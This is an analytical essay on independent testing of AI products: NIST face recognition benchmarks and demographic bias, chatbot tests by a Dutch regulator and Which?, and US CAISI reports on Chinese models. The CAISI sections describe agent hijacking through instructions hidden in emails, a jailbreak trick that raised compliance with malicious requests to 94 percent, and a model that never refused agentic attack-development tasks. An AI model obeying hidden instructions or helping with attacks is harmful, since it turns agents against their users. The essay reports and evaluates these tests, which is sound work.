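Sequestering the test images prevents a developer from training its software on them, but the developer still knows what kind of image to expect and can specialise in mugshots and visa portraits. NIST also limits developers to one entry every four months in the main tests (NIST, 2016), which makes it harder to learn about the hidden images by submitting many slightly different versions of the software.

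Software that recognises when it is being tested is less of a worry here than it was with Volkswagen's diesels, because a developer gains little by making its software less accurate for customers. A developer could submit a version too slow or too large to sell, but NIST also publishes figures for speed and memory use.

### Two kinds of error

The software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the system's owner, the software reports a match. A false match, or false positive, links photographs of two different people. A false non-match, or false negative, fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches.

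Each developer has its own scale for the scores. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed how four products scored two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A recent product from Paravision gave 0.41, a strong match on its scale, while a 2014 product from NEC gave 0.56, which was too low to count as a match.

Suppose a laboratory tests two products on 1,000 pairs of photographs that each show one person and 100,000 pairs that each show two different people.

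| | Threshold | False non-matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, developer's setting | 40 | 10 (1%) | 500 (0.5%) |
| Product B, developer's setting | 0.70 | 30 (3%) | 10 (0.01%) |
| Product A, stricter setting | 62 | 60 (6%) | 10 (0.01%) |

Product A's developer could truthfully advertise that its product misses a third as many genuine pairs as Product B, but A also makes 50 times as many false matches. When the laboratory raises A's threshold until it makes 10 false matches, the same number as B, A misses twice as many genuine pairs as B. NIST therefore picks a false match rate, finds the threshold at which each product reaches it, and then compares how many genuine pairs each product misses.

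Searching a database is harder than unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, because every face in the database is another chance for a false match. At a rate of one false match per million comparisons, a search through 12 million strangers would return 12 of them on average. This is acceptable in police work, where investigators may ask for the 50 most similar faces and have a person check them, but not at an automated airport gate.

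### The gains from 2014 to 2018

NIST (2018) announced that face recognition software had become 20 times better at searching a database between 2014 and 2018. This was a good comparison because NIST repeated exactly the test it had run on software submitted in October 2013, with a database of 1.6 million people.

| Searches that failed | Best product, October 2013 | Best product, June 2018 | Improvement |
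|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% (NEC) | 0.23% (Microsoft) | 18 times |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% (NEC) | 0.15% (Microsoft) | 19 times |
| Right person missed, with false positives in at most 1 in 1,000 searches | 9.7% (NEC) | 1.6% (Yitu) | 6 times |

The headline figure applies when an investigator looks through a list of candidates. For an automated system that must rarely raise a false alarm, the improvement was about sixfold. With 12 million people in the database, Microsoft's software failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45 percent of searches, but under the strict limit on false positives it missed the right person in 15.8 percent, and two competitors did better.

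Accuracy has continued to improve. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that the French company Idemia's software was right 99.88 percent of the time in a test with 12 million mugshots. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* reports that in July 2024 NEC's software missed only 0.15 percent of matches, with false positives limited to 1 in 1,000 searches. The article does not give the size of the database, so the figure is hard to compare precisely with those from 2018. In 2026 Grother said that a leading product will always find a person who is in the database, provided the stored photograph is not too old and the new one is unaltered and of reasonable quality. He listed twins, children, injuries and long-term ageing among the remaining difficulties.

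The figures in Grother and colleagues' 2018 report suggest that this improvement came mainly from new technology, although they write that NIST's evaluations "have fostered improvements in the state of the art". NIST had also tested the industry in 2010 and 2013, and between those rounds NEC cut its misses by about 30 percent and other active developers cut theirs by around 10 percent. The large gains came after 2013, when developers replaced their old methods with convolutional neural networks, a type of AI that learns to recognise images from examples. Since NIST was testing in both periods, its tests cannot explain why progress suddenly sped up.

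The tests probably helped the new method spread. They showed that at least 28 developers had overtaken the best product of 2013, while some products still failed in more than half of searches. Buyers could see which products did well and which did badly, and Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) relayed advice to update their software or invite new bids. Developers also got technical feedback after each phase. Measuring the effect would require comparing face recognition with a similar technology that had no public ranking.

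### The 2019 study of demographic differences

NIST's best-known face recognition report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), examined whether the software works equally well for everyone. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were police mugshots and photographs from visa applications, immigration applications and border crossings.

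False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In one-to-one comparisons of good photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. If a threshold gives one false positive in 100,000 comparisons between Eastern Europeans, a hundredfold difference means one in 1,000 for the worst-affected group.

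An owner cannot easily correct this by setting a separate threshold for each group, because the system usually cannot determine which group the person in the photograph belongs to. Academic studies had often adjusted the threshold for each group to equalise false positive rates, which hid the largest difference between groups.

False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. Black people had the lowest rate in mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates in the poorer images from border crossings. Someone who looked only at false negatives in mugshots could have concluded that the software worked best on black faces, even though mugshots also produced more false positives for African Americans than for white people.

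The products also varied greatly. Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training images matter, though NIST did not investigate causes. In database searches, software from Idemia, NEC and a few other developers showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Grother and colleagues refused to average the results across products, comparing this to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami.

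They also explained why many developers had not dealt with the problem. NIST had been giving developers demographic results for one-to-one software since 2017, hoping they would reduce the differences, but the tests mainly gave them an incentive to lower false negatives overall. Like the nursing homes, the developers had more reason to work on the measure that decided their public standing. NIST said it would start reporting accuracy in a way that pushed them towards equal false positive rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists how many times higher each one-to-one algorithm's false match rate is in the worst-affected group than in the least-affected group.

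### How people used the results

Most readers learned about the 2019 study through short summaries. FedScoop reported that the algorithms misidentified people of colour more often than white people, and women more often than men. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, stressed that the most accurate products had "undetectable" differences, and said this called into question claims of inherent bias.

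The trade group was right that developers can avoid large differences. But the word "undetectable" described false positives in database searches by a few developers' products, and most of the algorithms NIST tested showed differences. FedScoop's summary was closer to the overall result, but it did not tell buyers that choosing another product might largely solve the problem.

NIST wrote the study partly for policymakers but didn't propose a limit they could put into law. Nobody had formally specified how large a difference was tolerable in any use of biometrics, and NIST said a standard should account for the consequences of errors, which vary by use. A false positive might delay a traveller at a gate or lead the police to accuse an innocent person.

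Companies advertise their good results. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced several first places and "Top Tier in Fairness", and said users could be confident that they complied with "the most demanding AI regulations in the world". NIST had measured error rates, not compliance with any law. Its reports include a notice that naming a product does not imply endorsement, and Grother states in slides that the benchmarks are not a certification.

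It is unclear how far the differences between groups have narrowed. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported in July 2022 that they had decreased, but that the size of the improvement was difficult to measure. Large differences remain in some products. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes an algorithm that produced about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Another algorithm's false positive rate for every group was within three times its rate for Eastern European women.

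Part of that difference comes from the test database, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. If most false matches are between women from the same region, the East Asian women had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match (94,115 ÷ 27,994). Adjusting for this would reduce the 200-fold difference to roughly 60-fold, which is still large, and might account for most of the threefold difference in the better product.

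### What the tests leave out

Participation is voluntary. In 2018 some companies that sold or claimed to have face recognition software did not enter, so NIST could not tell buyers anything about their products. The rankings are still useful because the entrants, by the usual account, made up most of the industry, but they do not help a person whom a shop or police force misidentifies with software that NIST never received. Buyers could press the missing companies to enter by refusing to consider untested products.

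Developers also choose which version to send. NIST tests prototypes, which may differ from anything on sale, and agencies may keep using software years older than the version in the rankings. NIST lists each entry's name and date, so a buyer can ask for the tested version. It also advises owners to measure their own software on their own images.

Critics object most often to the photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* raises the concern that errors, and the differences between groups, are larger in uncontrolled settings. The 2019 study used no images from the internet or from video surveillance. NIST replied that it had found large differences even in good photographs, that its border images were of lower quality, and that many real systems use standardised portraits. This fairly defends the results for passports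 and mugshots, but it does not answer the critics' point about street cameras. The 2018 accuracy tests included webcam images and frames from surveillance-style video but did not examine demographic differences.

The tests also do not cover the people who act on a match. NIST's slides mention the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches. The FTC barred the company from using face surveillance for five years. A high score in NIST's tests would not have guaranteed better results there, because the cameras, the stored photographs and the staff also affect what happens to a customer.

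### The AI Technology Evaluation

On 27 July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a similar programme for a much wider range of AI models. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs both AITE and the face tests. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit a model for NIST to test. Anyone who accepts the rules can apply, though NIST plans to admit only a few new tests and models in the first phase.

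The three initial tests measure how well models that handle both images and text analyse pictures. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of an example model, where lower scores are better.

| Test | What the model must do | Trials | Example model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Tell whether a measurement shows one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | 0.27 (mean squared error) |
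| Human genome variants | Judge whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly | 10,000 | 0.56 (average error rate) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.07 (weighted cost of errors) |

The genome score averages two error rates. Random guessing would give about 0.50, and the example model did slightly worse.

In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with uncertainty. The results page will also identify the organisation that submitted each model. In August 2026 the page listed only "Example Model 1", so NIST had not yet published a result about a named product. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests.

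The first three tests on AITE, NIST's AI evaluation platform, have expert-labelled answers and measure accuracy, as the face tests do. None produces a finding about behaviour, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes AITE as focused on safety analysis. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's results may not carry over to new data or tasks.

Data providers will have considerable influence over the protocol, because they propose the task and supply the images. A company that provided both a dataset and a model would have an advantage on its own test. Keeping the data hidden from developers may also be harder with AI models. Face recognition companies send their software to NIST, which can run it itself, but if NIST tested an AI model through the developer's public service, its questions would pass through the developer's computers.

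## Regulators and consumer groups that test chatbots

NIST can test a company's face recognition software only if the company sends it in, but anyone can open a chatbot's website and type a question. Regulators, consumer groups and universities now test chatbots without needing the developer's permission and publish findings about named products. However, the developer can change the product the following day.

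### The Dutch test of voting advice

Fifteen parties held seats in the Dutch parliament before the general election of 29 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). Two established online guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, each ask voters 30 questions about policy and show which parties come closest to their answers. Some people ask a chatbot instead. In a survey reported in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 percent of those aged 55 and over.

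The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, tested how good this advice was. The guides already recorded where each party stood, so the authority could invent voters whose opinions were typical of one party and know which party a good adviser should name. It gave these profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat and asked for the three best-matching parties. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 invented voters. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025), written for Euronews, reports 200 for each party, which would make 3,000. Either number is large enough that chance is only a minor source of error.

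The authority announced the results eight days before the election. According to its press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the chatbots put either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for GroenLinks-PvdA. The combined figure was above 80 percent for one chatbot, which the press release does not name.

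If every party had the same number of profiles, 2 in 15 of the invented voters, or about 13 percent, supported one of these two parties, and a perfect adviser would have put one of the two first that often. The chatbots did so 56 percent of the time, which means they sent at least 43 of every 100 voters to one of these parties when the voter's profile belonged to another. The worst chatbot did this to at least 67 of every 100.

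The authority's strongest finding is that four parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when a voter's answers exactly matched the party's positions. There is much less room for disagreement about such a voter than about one who falls between two parties, where the result can reasonably depend on which questions the guides' makers ask and how they describe each party.

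Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick whichever party seems a safe choice for a given side of politics and fail to tell similar parties apart. This could explain why the chatbots recommended the two big parties, which led the polls, but not why they also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, since it is a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage.

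University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test of chatbots' own political positions from February and March 2026, in which models including ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen took positions on statements from Danish election quizzes. The researchers concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice. But a model's own leaning is weak evidence about its advice, because a left-leaning model could still match conservative voters to a conservative party. The Dutch authority tested the advice directly and found that the chatbots favoured one party on the left and another on the right, which a leaning to one side cannot explain.

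The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on developers to prevent it. Van der Burgt wanted chatbots to refuse such requests, as they do when someone asks how to make an improvised weapon. Refusals may be hard to enforce. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that most had guardrails against taking political positions, but only Gemini's and Claude Sonnet 4's were hard to get round. A broad refusal would also block useful help. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, found that people without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot that explained the terms in a voting guide, and to feel better informed afterwards. Zhu advised asking chatbots about the parties but not for a recommendation.

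### What changed after the warning

The authority issued another warning shortly before the municipal elections of 18 March 2026. NL Times' *voting aid* page carried a headline on 12 March that chatbots ignored local parties. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post from a company that sells encrypted email, reports that the authority had added Claude to the original four chatbots, and that fewer than 1 percent of their recommendations named a specific local party. Local parties often win a large share of the vote in these elections. This figure does not show whether the chatbots had become less likely to favour the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA.

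There is little sign that developers changed their products. *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen* (Heerma, 2026), a letter from the interior minister to parliament, reports talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their responsibilities in elections but mentions no change to either company's chatbot. *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), a member of parliament's questions with the minister's answers, adds that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting guides. European law treats AI systems used to influence people's votes as high-risk, but the Netherlands was still drafting the legislation it needed to enforce this.

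The creator of one small voting guide, a website built on Claude, took it offline after local news outlets reported that AI guides were recommending parties that were not standing.

The minister also explained that the government had always stayed out of voting guides because it has to be neutral in elections. This is a good reason to leave tests of voting advice to an independent regulator, because a ministry would be judging products that might recommend, or ignore, its own minister's party.

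### Which? and its scores for chatbots

The Dutch authority wanted people to stop using chatbots for one purpose, whereas the British consumer group Which? ranks them by name for people who will use them regardless. In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, using a clean browser each time so that earlier questions could not affect the answers. Experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which covers, for example, whether health advice comes with a clear warning to consult a doctor.

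In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five tools with 15 personal finance questions chosen from popular online searches. It based its marking partly on a framework from Stanford University.

| Overall score out of 100 | September 2025, 40 questions | 2026, 15 finance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 |
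| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 |
| Meta AI | 55 | Not tested |

Some questions contained deliberate mistakes. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes one that asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are British tax-free savings accounts. The actual allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Meta AI, which had the lowest overall score, corrected it.

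A chatbot can gain or lose many points on the overall score for things other than accuracy, so the score is easy to misread. The Star's *'Glaring errors': You still can't trust any AI answer, research shows* (2026) reported slightly different figures and described them as percentages of correct answers. In the finance test, Gemini beat Perplexity by 8.8 points before rounding. Half of that gap, 4.4 points, came from ethical responsibility, which counts for a fifth of the total and on which Gemini scored 69 and Perplexity 47. Warnings are useful to a reader who might otherwise act on bad advice, but a developer could also raise the score by adding a standard warning to every financial answer, without making the advice any more accurate.

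Google replied that 15 questions were not a representative sample. OpenAI said its own tests, with ChatGPT's search tool switched on, had produced different results. Microsoft pointed out that Copilot links to its sources, and Perplexity did not comment.

Apple had complained that Consumer Reports tested its laptops with an unusual setting, whereas OpenAI wanted testers to use a feature that some customers may not turn on. That objection cannot explain every error, because some of ChatGPT's answers linked to websites, which suggests it was searching at least some of the time. Neither test shows what a paying subscriber would get from a more capable version.

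### How much 40 questions can show

Which? reviewed 228 answers in 2025, 40 from each of five tools and 28 from Google AI Overviews, so no tool answered the same question more than once. Because Google does not show an overview for every search, Which? adjusted the AI Overviews score in proportion and called it comparable. This adjustment cannot make the comparison fair if Google shows overviews mainly for easier questions.

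The questions themselves are a small sample of what people might ask, and a different 40 would have produced different averages. Which? reported only overall scores, so the size of this error depends on an assumption about individual answers. Suppose that the gap between two chatbots' marks varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference between their averages is then:

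1.96 × 25 ÷ √40 = 7.7 points

By this estimate, Meta AI, 16 points behind Perplexity, was clearly worse. Perplexity's 7-point lead over ChatGPT could be due to chance, and the top four are too close to rank with any confidence. If the standard deviation were only 15 points, the margin would be 4.6 and ChatGPT would be clearly behind Perplexity, but the top four would still be indistinguishable. With a standard deviation of 25, establishing a 3-point lead would take about 270 questions.

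With 15 questions, the margin is 12.7 points, so even the gap between first and last place in the finance test could be due to chance. Google was right about the sample, but the main problem is its size, because popular searches are a reasonable guide to what people want to know. Perplexity's fall from first to joint last is also hard to interpret, because the topics, the marking criteria and probably the model had all changed.

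Josh Wilson, who ran the finance test, gave a better defence of small samples. He told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that the potential for harm would be enormous even if only one user in 20 received such bad answers. One answer is enough to show that a chatbot can recommend a savings product that does not exist, as ChatGPT did, but not how often this happens or whether a competitor does it less.

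Human marking adds another kind of error. Marking is easiest when the markers know the right answer. Fortune (2024) described a January 2024 test in which election officials and AI researchers rated five models' answers to voters' questions, such as where to find the nearest polling place. Officials can check an address, but whether someone should withhold money from a bad builder is partly a matter of judgment, and Which? marked Gemini's answer against its own advice. Which? also sells financial guidance that competes with free chatbots, which gives it a reason to be strict. Strict marking would probably lower all the scores more than it would change their order. The ranking would be at greater risk if markers favoured certain brands. Which? does not say whether its experts marked blind, as the judges in the AD-X2 battery test did, or knew which chatbot had written each answer.

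### Ordinary use and the laboratory

A state AI institute that tests only the underlying model could miss many of the problems that Which? found, because they came from the whole product. Copilot showed an advertisement for a company that buys homes quickly, often for less than the market price. ChatGPT sent someone looking for a lost pension to a service that no longer exists. When a question about travel insurance did not mention Britain, three of the chatbots gave information useless to a British customer.

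A chatbot is also unlikely to recognise a question about savings accounts as a test, because real customers ask the same thing. The Dutch profiles were less natural. A voter is more likely to act like the Los Angeles woman described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), who took a photograph and asked Claude for help with dozens of local contests.

Laboratories are better at finding rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 percent of questions, a 40-question test has only a 33 percent chance of producing one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). A laboratory can run thousands of trials and change one condition at a time. With the developer's help, it can also test a model before release or with its safeguards removed, which no customer can do. Consumer questions like these also don't test whether a chatbot would exceed its instructions on a long task or break into another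 computer.

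## The US AI institute's reports on Chinese models

The US AI institute tests whether models can break into computers. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published results for named models from three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. These reports include American models only for comparison.

The institute has changed its name twice. NIST records that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence". By late October the institute was called CAISSI. It published all its reports on Chinese models as CAISI.

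### The first DeepSeek report and the Secretary's statement

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, summarises the first report. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

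The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert the agent from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

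In a statement NIST printed above these findings, Secretary Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim roughly summarises the test scores. The second goes well beyond them, because CAISI had tested only one foreign developer, DeepSeek, and the hijacked agents did their damage in a simulated environment.

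CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Scoring such a test requires someone to decide which political statements are misleading, and the American government is a party to many of the disputes those statements concern.

The Department of Commerce has a commercial interest of a kind that product testers normally avoid. Lutnick ends his statement by promising continued American leadership in AI, so the department was measuring the competitors of companies it wants to succeed. The measurements could still be right, but readers need enough technical detail to check them without trusting the department. The later reports are better for this than Lutnick's summary.

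### One score from many tests

The second report, on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out on 1 May 2026 without a statement from the Secretary. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the best American models.

To get one figure from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. If two pupils sit different papers, their raw marks are not comparable, because one paper may be harder. A statistician can instead estimate the ability of every pupil and the difficulty of every question at the same time, choosing the values that best fit the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats each model as a pupil and each task as a question. On the scale that it uses in its charts, the odds of success are:

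odds = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has even odds of solving it. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten, and an extra 200 points by about three. The scores below are CAISI's, and the last column is calculated from them using the formula.

| Model | Ability score (95% confidence) | Chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
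|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 93% |
| Anthropic Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 50% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 43% |

CAISI then plots each model's score against its release date, draws a trend line through the American models that set a new record when they came out, and does the same for the Chinese ones. V4 Pro scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. "Eight months behind" therefore means that the best American models had reached V4 Pro's level eight months before it came out, and does not predict how long DeepSeek will need to catch up.

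The statistical error in the lag is fairly small. Opus 4.6 scored about 200 points more than V4 Pro and came out roughly six months after GPT-5, so the American frontier was rising by about 33 points a month. An error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score would change the estimated lag by a little less than a month.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. The method assumes that a single ability explains a model's results on every kind of task, but V4 Pro's results were uneven. It did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and much worse on abstract reasoning, where it scored 46 percent to Opus's 63. Any single score for such a model depends on the weight given to each subject, just as a garden shredder's grade depends on the weight given to safety.

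### Private benchmarks and a chosen competitor

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI explained the disagreement by pointing to benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro did badly on three of them:

- **ARC-AGI-2**, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used a version that is not public, though a few outside parties may have seen it.
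- **PortBench**, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.
- **CTF-Archive-Diamond**, a set of difficult hacking exercises. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the tasks.

A sceptic could object that the eight-month gap depends on tests that nobody outside can inspect. The report's own figures partly support this objection. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each subject equally. Applying that rule to the nine benchmarks that V4 Pro took gives the two unpublished ones 30 percent of the total weight, and the hacking exercises another 20 percent. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the seven public benchmarks and lost on three, so the lag would probably have been shorter without the unpublished tests. V4 Pro would still have lagged, since it scored 32 percent to Opus's 46 on the hacking exercises,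 which are public.

Keeping some questions private is still good practice, for the same reason that NIST hides its face photographs. Private questions also help when the public ones have become too easy. All four models scored at least 90 percent on the mathematics benchmarks, so those scores make it hard to tell them apart.

The reason V4 Pro did worse on the unpublished tests is less clear. DeepSeek may have trained it on public questions, or the unpublished tests may require skills it lacks. CAISI could find out by writing new questions in the style of a public benchmark. If V4 Pro's score fell sharply on the new questions and other models' scores did not, training on the old ones would be the likely cause.

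CAISI's best answer to the charge that it picked convenient tests is that it committed to the whole set before seeing the results. A dated public list of the benchmarks would let outsiders confirm this.

The cost comparison is open to a similar complaint. CAISI compared V4 Pro with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, after removing models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text that developers charge for). This removed every expensive American model, and DeepSeek would have looked much cheaper next to those. But a buyer who wants to save money can still use the comparison to see whether an American company sells something similar for less. The two models' ability scores are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

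V4 Pro was still cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. The range is wide partly because DeepSeek charged over twice as much as OpenAI for new text that the model reads, but 23 percent less for text that it writes. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failed attempts.

CAISI's 2025 report found that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's, but its 2026 report mostly found the opposite and listed that result among the key findings. This is some evidence that the technical staff were reporting what they measured rather than trying to make DeepSeek look expensive.

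### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful of the reports for learning how the institute works. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The report is dated 8 July but quotes a share valuation from 17 July, so CAISI must have revised or finished it after that date.

CAISI downloaded the model's files from Hugging Face, a public platform, and ran them on servers it rented, so Z.ai could not see the questions, supply a special version or refuse to take part. A tester who buys a car anonymously has the same protection. However, CAISI warned that the results may not match what customers get from Z.ai's own online service, which could have extra filters.

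A tester who runs someone else's model may set it up badly and blame the developer for the result. To reduce this risk, CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends and the compressed version of the model that Z.ai appears to offer its own customers. For the mathematics tests it used an instruction written by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results. A similar check against a known result might have kept Consumer Reports from testing infant seats at twice the intended speed.

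The table gives some of the scores in percent, with standard errors.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known security flaws into attacks) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | Not tested | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, unpublished) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
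| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

On PortBench, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two-point gap between GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro is small enough to be due to chance.

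CAISI printed Z.ai's claims beside its own results. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, with capability roughly between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI thought the first claim was probably right. It disputed the second because GLM-5.2 had scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. GLM-5.2 was also 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, so readers do not have to rely on the unpublished test alone. Printing both the claims and the results lets readers see where the two disagree, but it is weaker than prior notice because Z.ai wrote its claims before it knew what CAISI had found. The report does not mention asking the company to comment.

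### Safeguards on and off

CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place in every test, but in only some tests did it turn on the filters that American developers add around their models.

| | American closed models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Added filters switched off | No added filters |
| Safeguard and security tests | Added filters on, as customers get them | No added filters, as on a user's own computer |

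It makes sense to test capability without filters, which would hide part of what a model can do, and to test safeguards with them, since that is what the public would encounter. But the combination makes the American models look as strong as possible in one half of the report and as well protected as possible in the other, and no ordinary customer can buy a model that is both. For someone using the public version of GPT-5.5 for hacking, its lead over GLM-5.2 would be smaller than in the capability scores, because the filters would block some requests.

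GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would have counted against it.

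No published hijacking attack that CAISI tried succeeded against Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model also resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American models. This is a much better result than DeepSeek's in 2025. It doesn't show that the earlier report led to the improvement, because the models come from different companies and CAISI does not know why Z.ai's was more resistant.

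These results describe an unmodified copy of the model. The report points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals. A good safeguard score therefore indicates less protection than the same score would for a closed model.

### Six months or eight

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of four months.

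The detailed scores make it doubtful that the change in the estimated lag, from eight months in May to six in July, shows Chinese developers catching up. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within 2.1 points of each other on each of the seven non-hacking benchmarks used for both, yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to a model released four months later. GLM-5.2's better results on the hacking exercises explain some of this difference, but CAISI had also changed the set of benchmarks. The July table omits the abstract reasoning test, on which V4 Pro had done very badly, and adds ExploitBench. Euro NCAP's star ratings are also hard to compare when its tests change, but it announces those changes years ahead.

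### The joint report on Kimi K3

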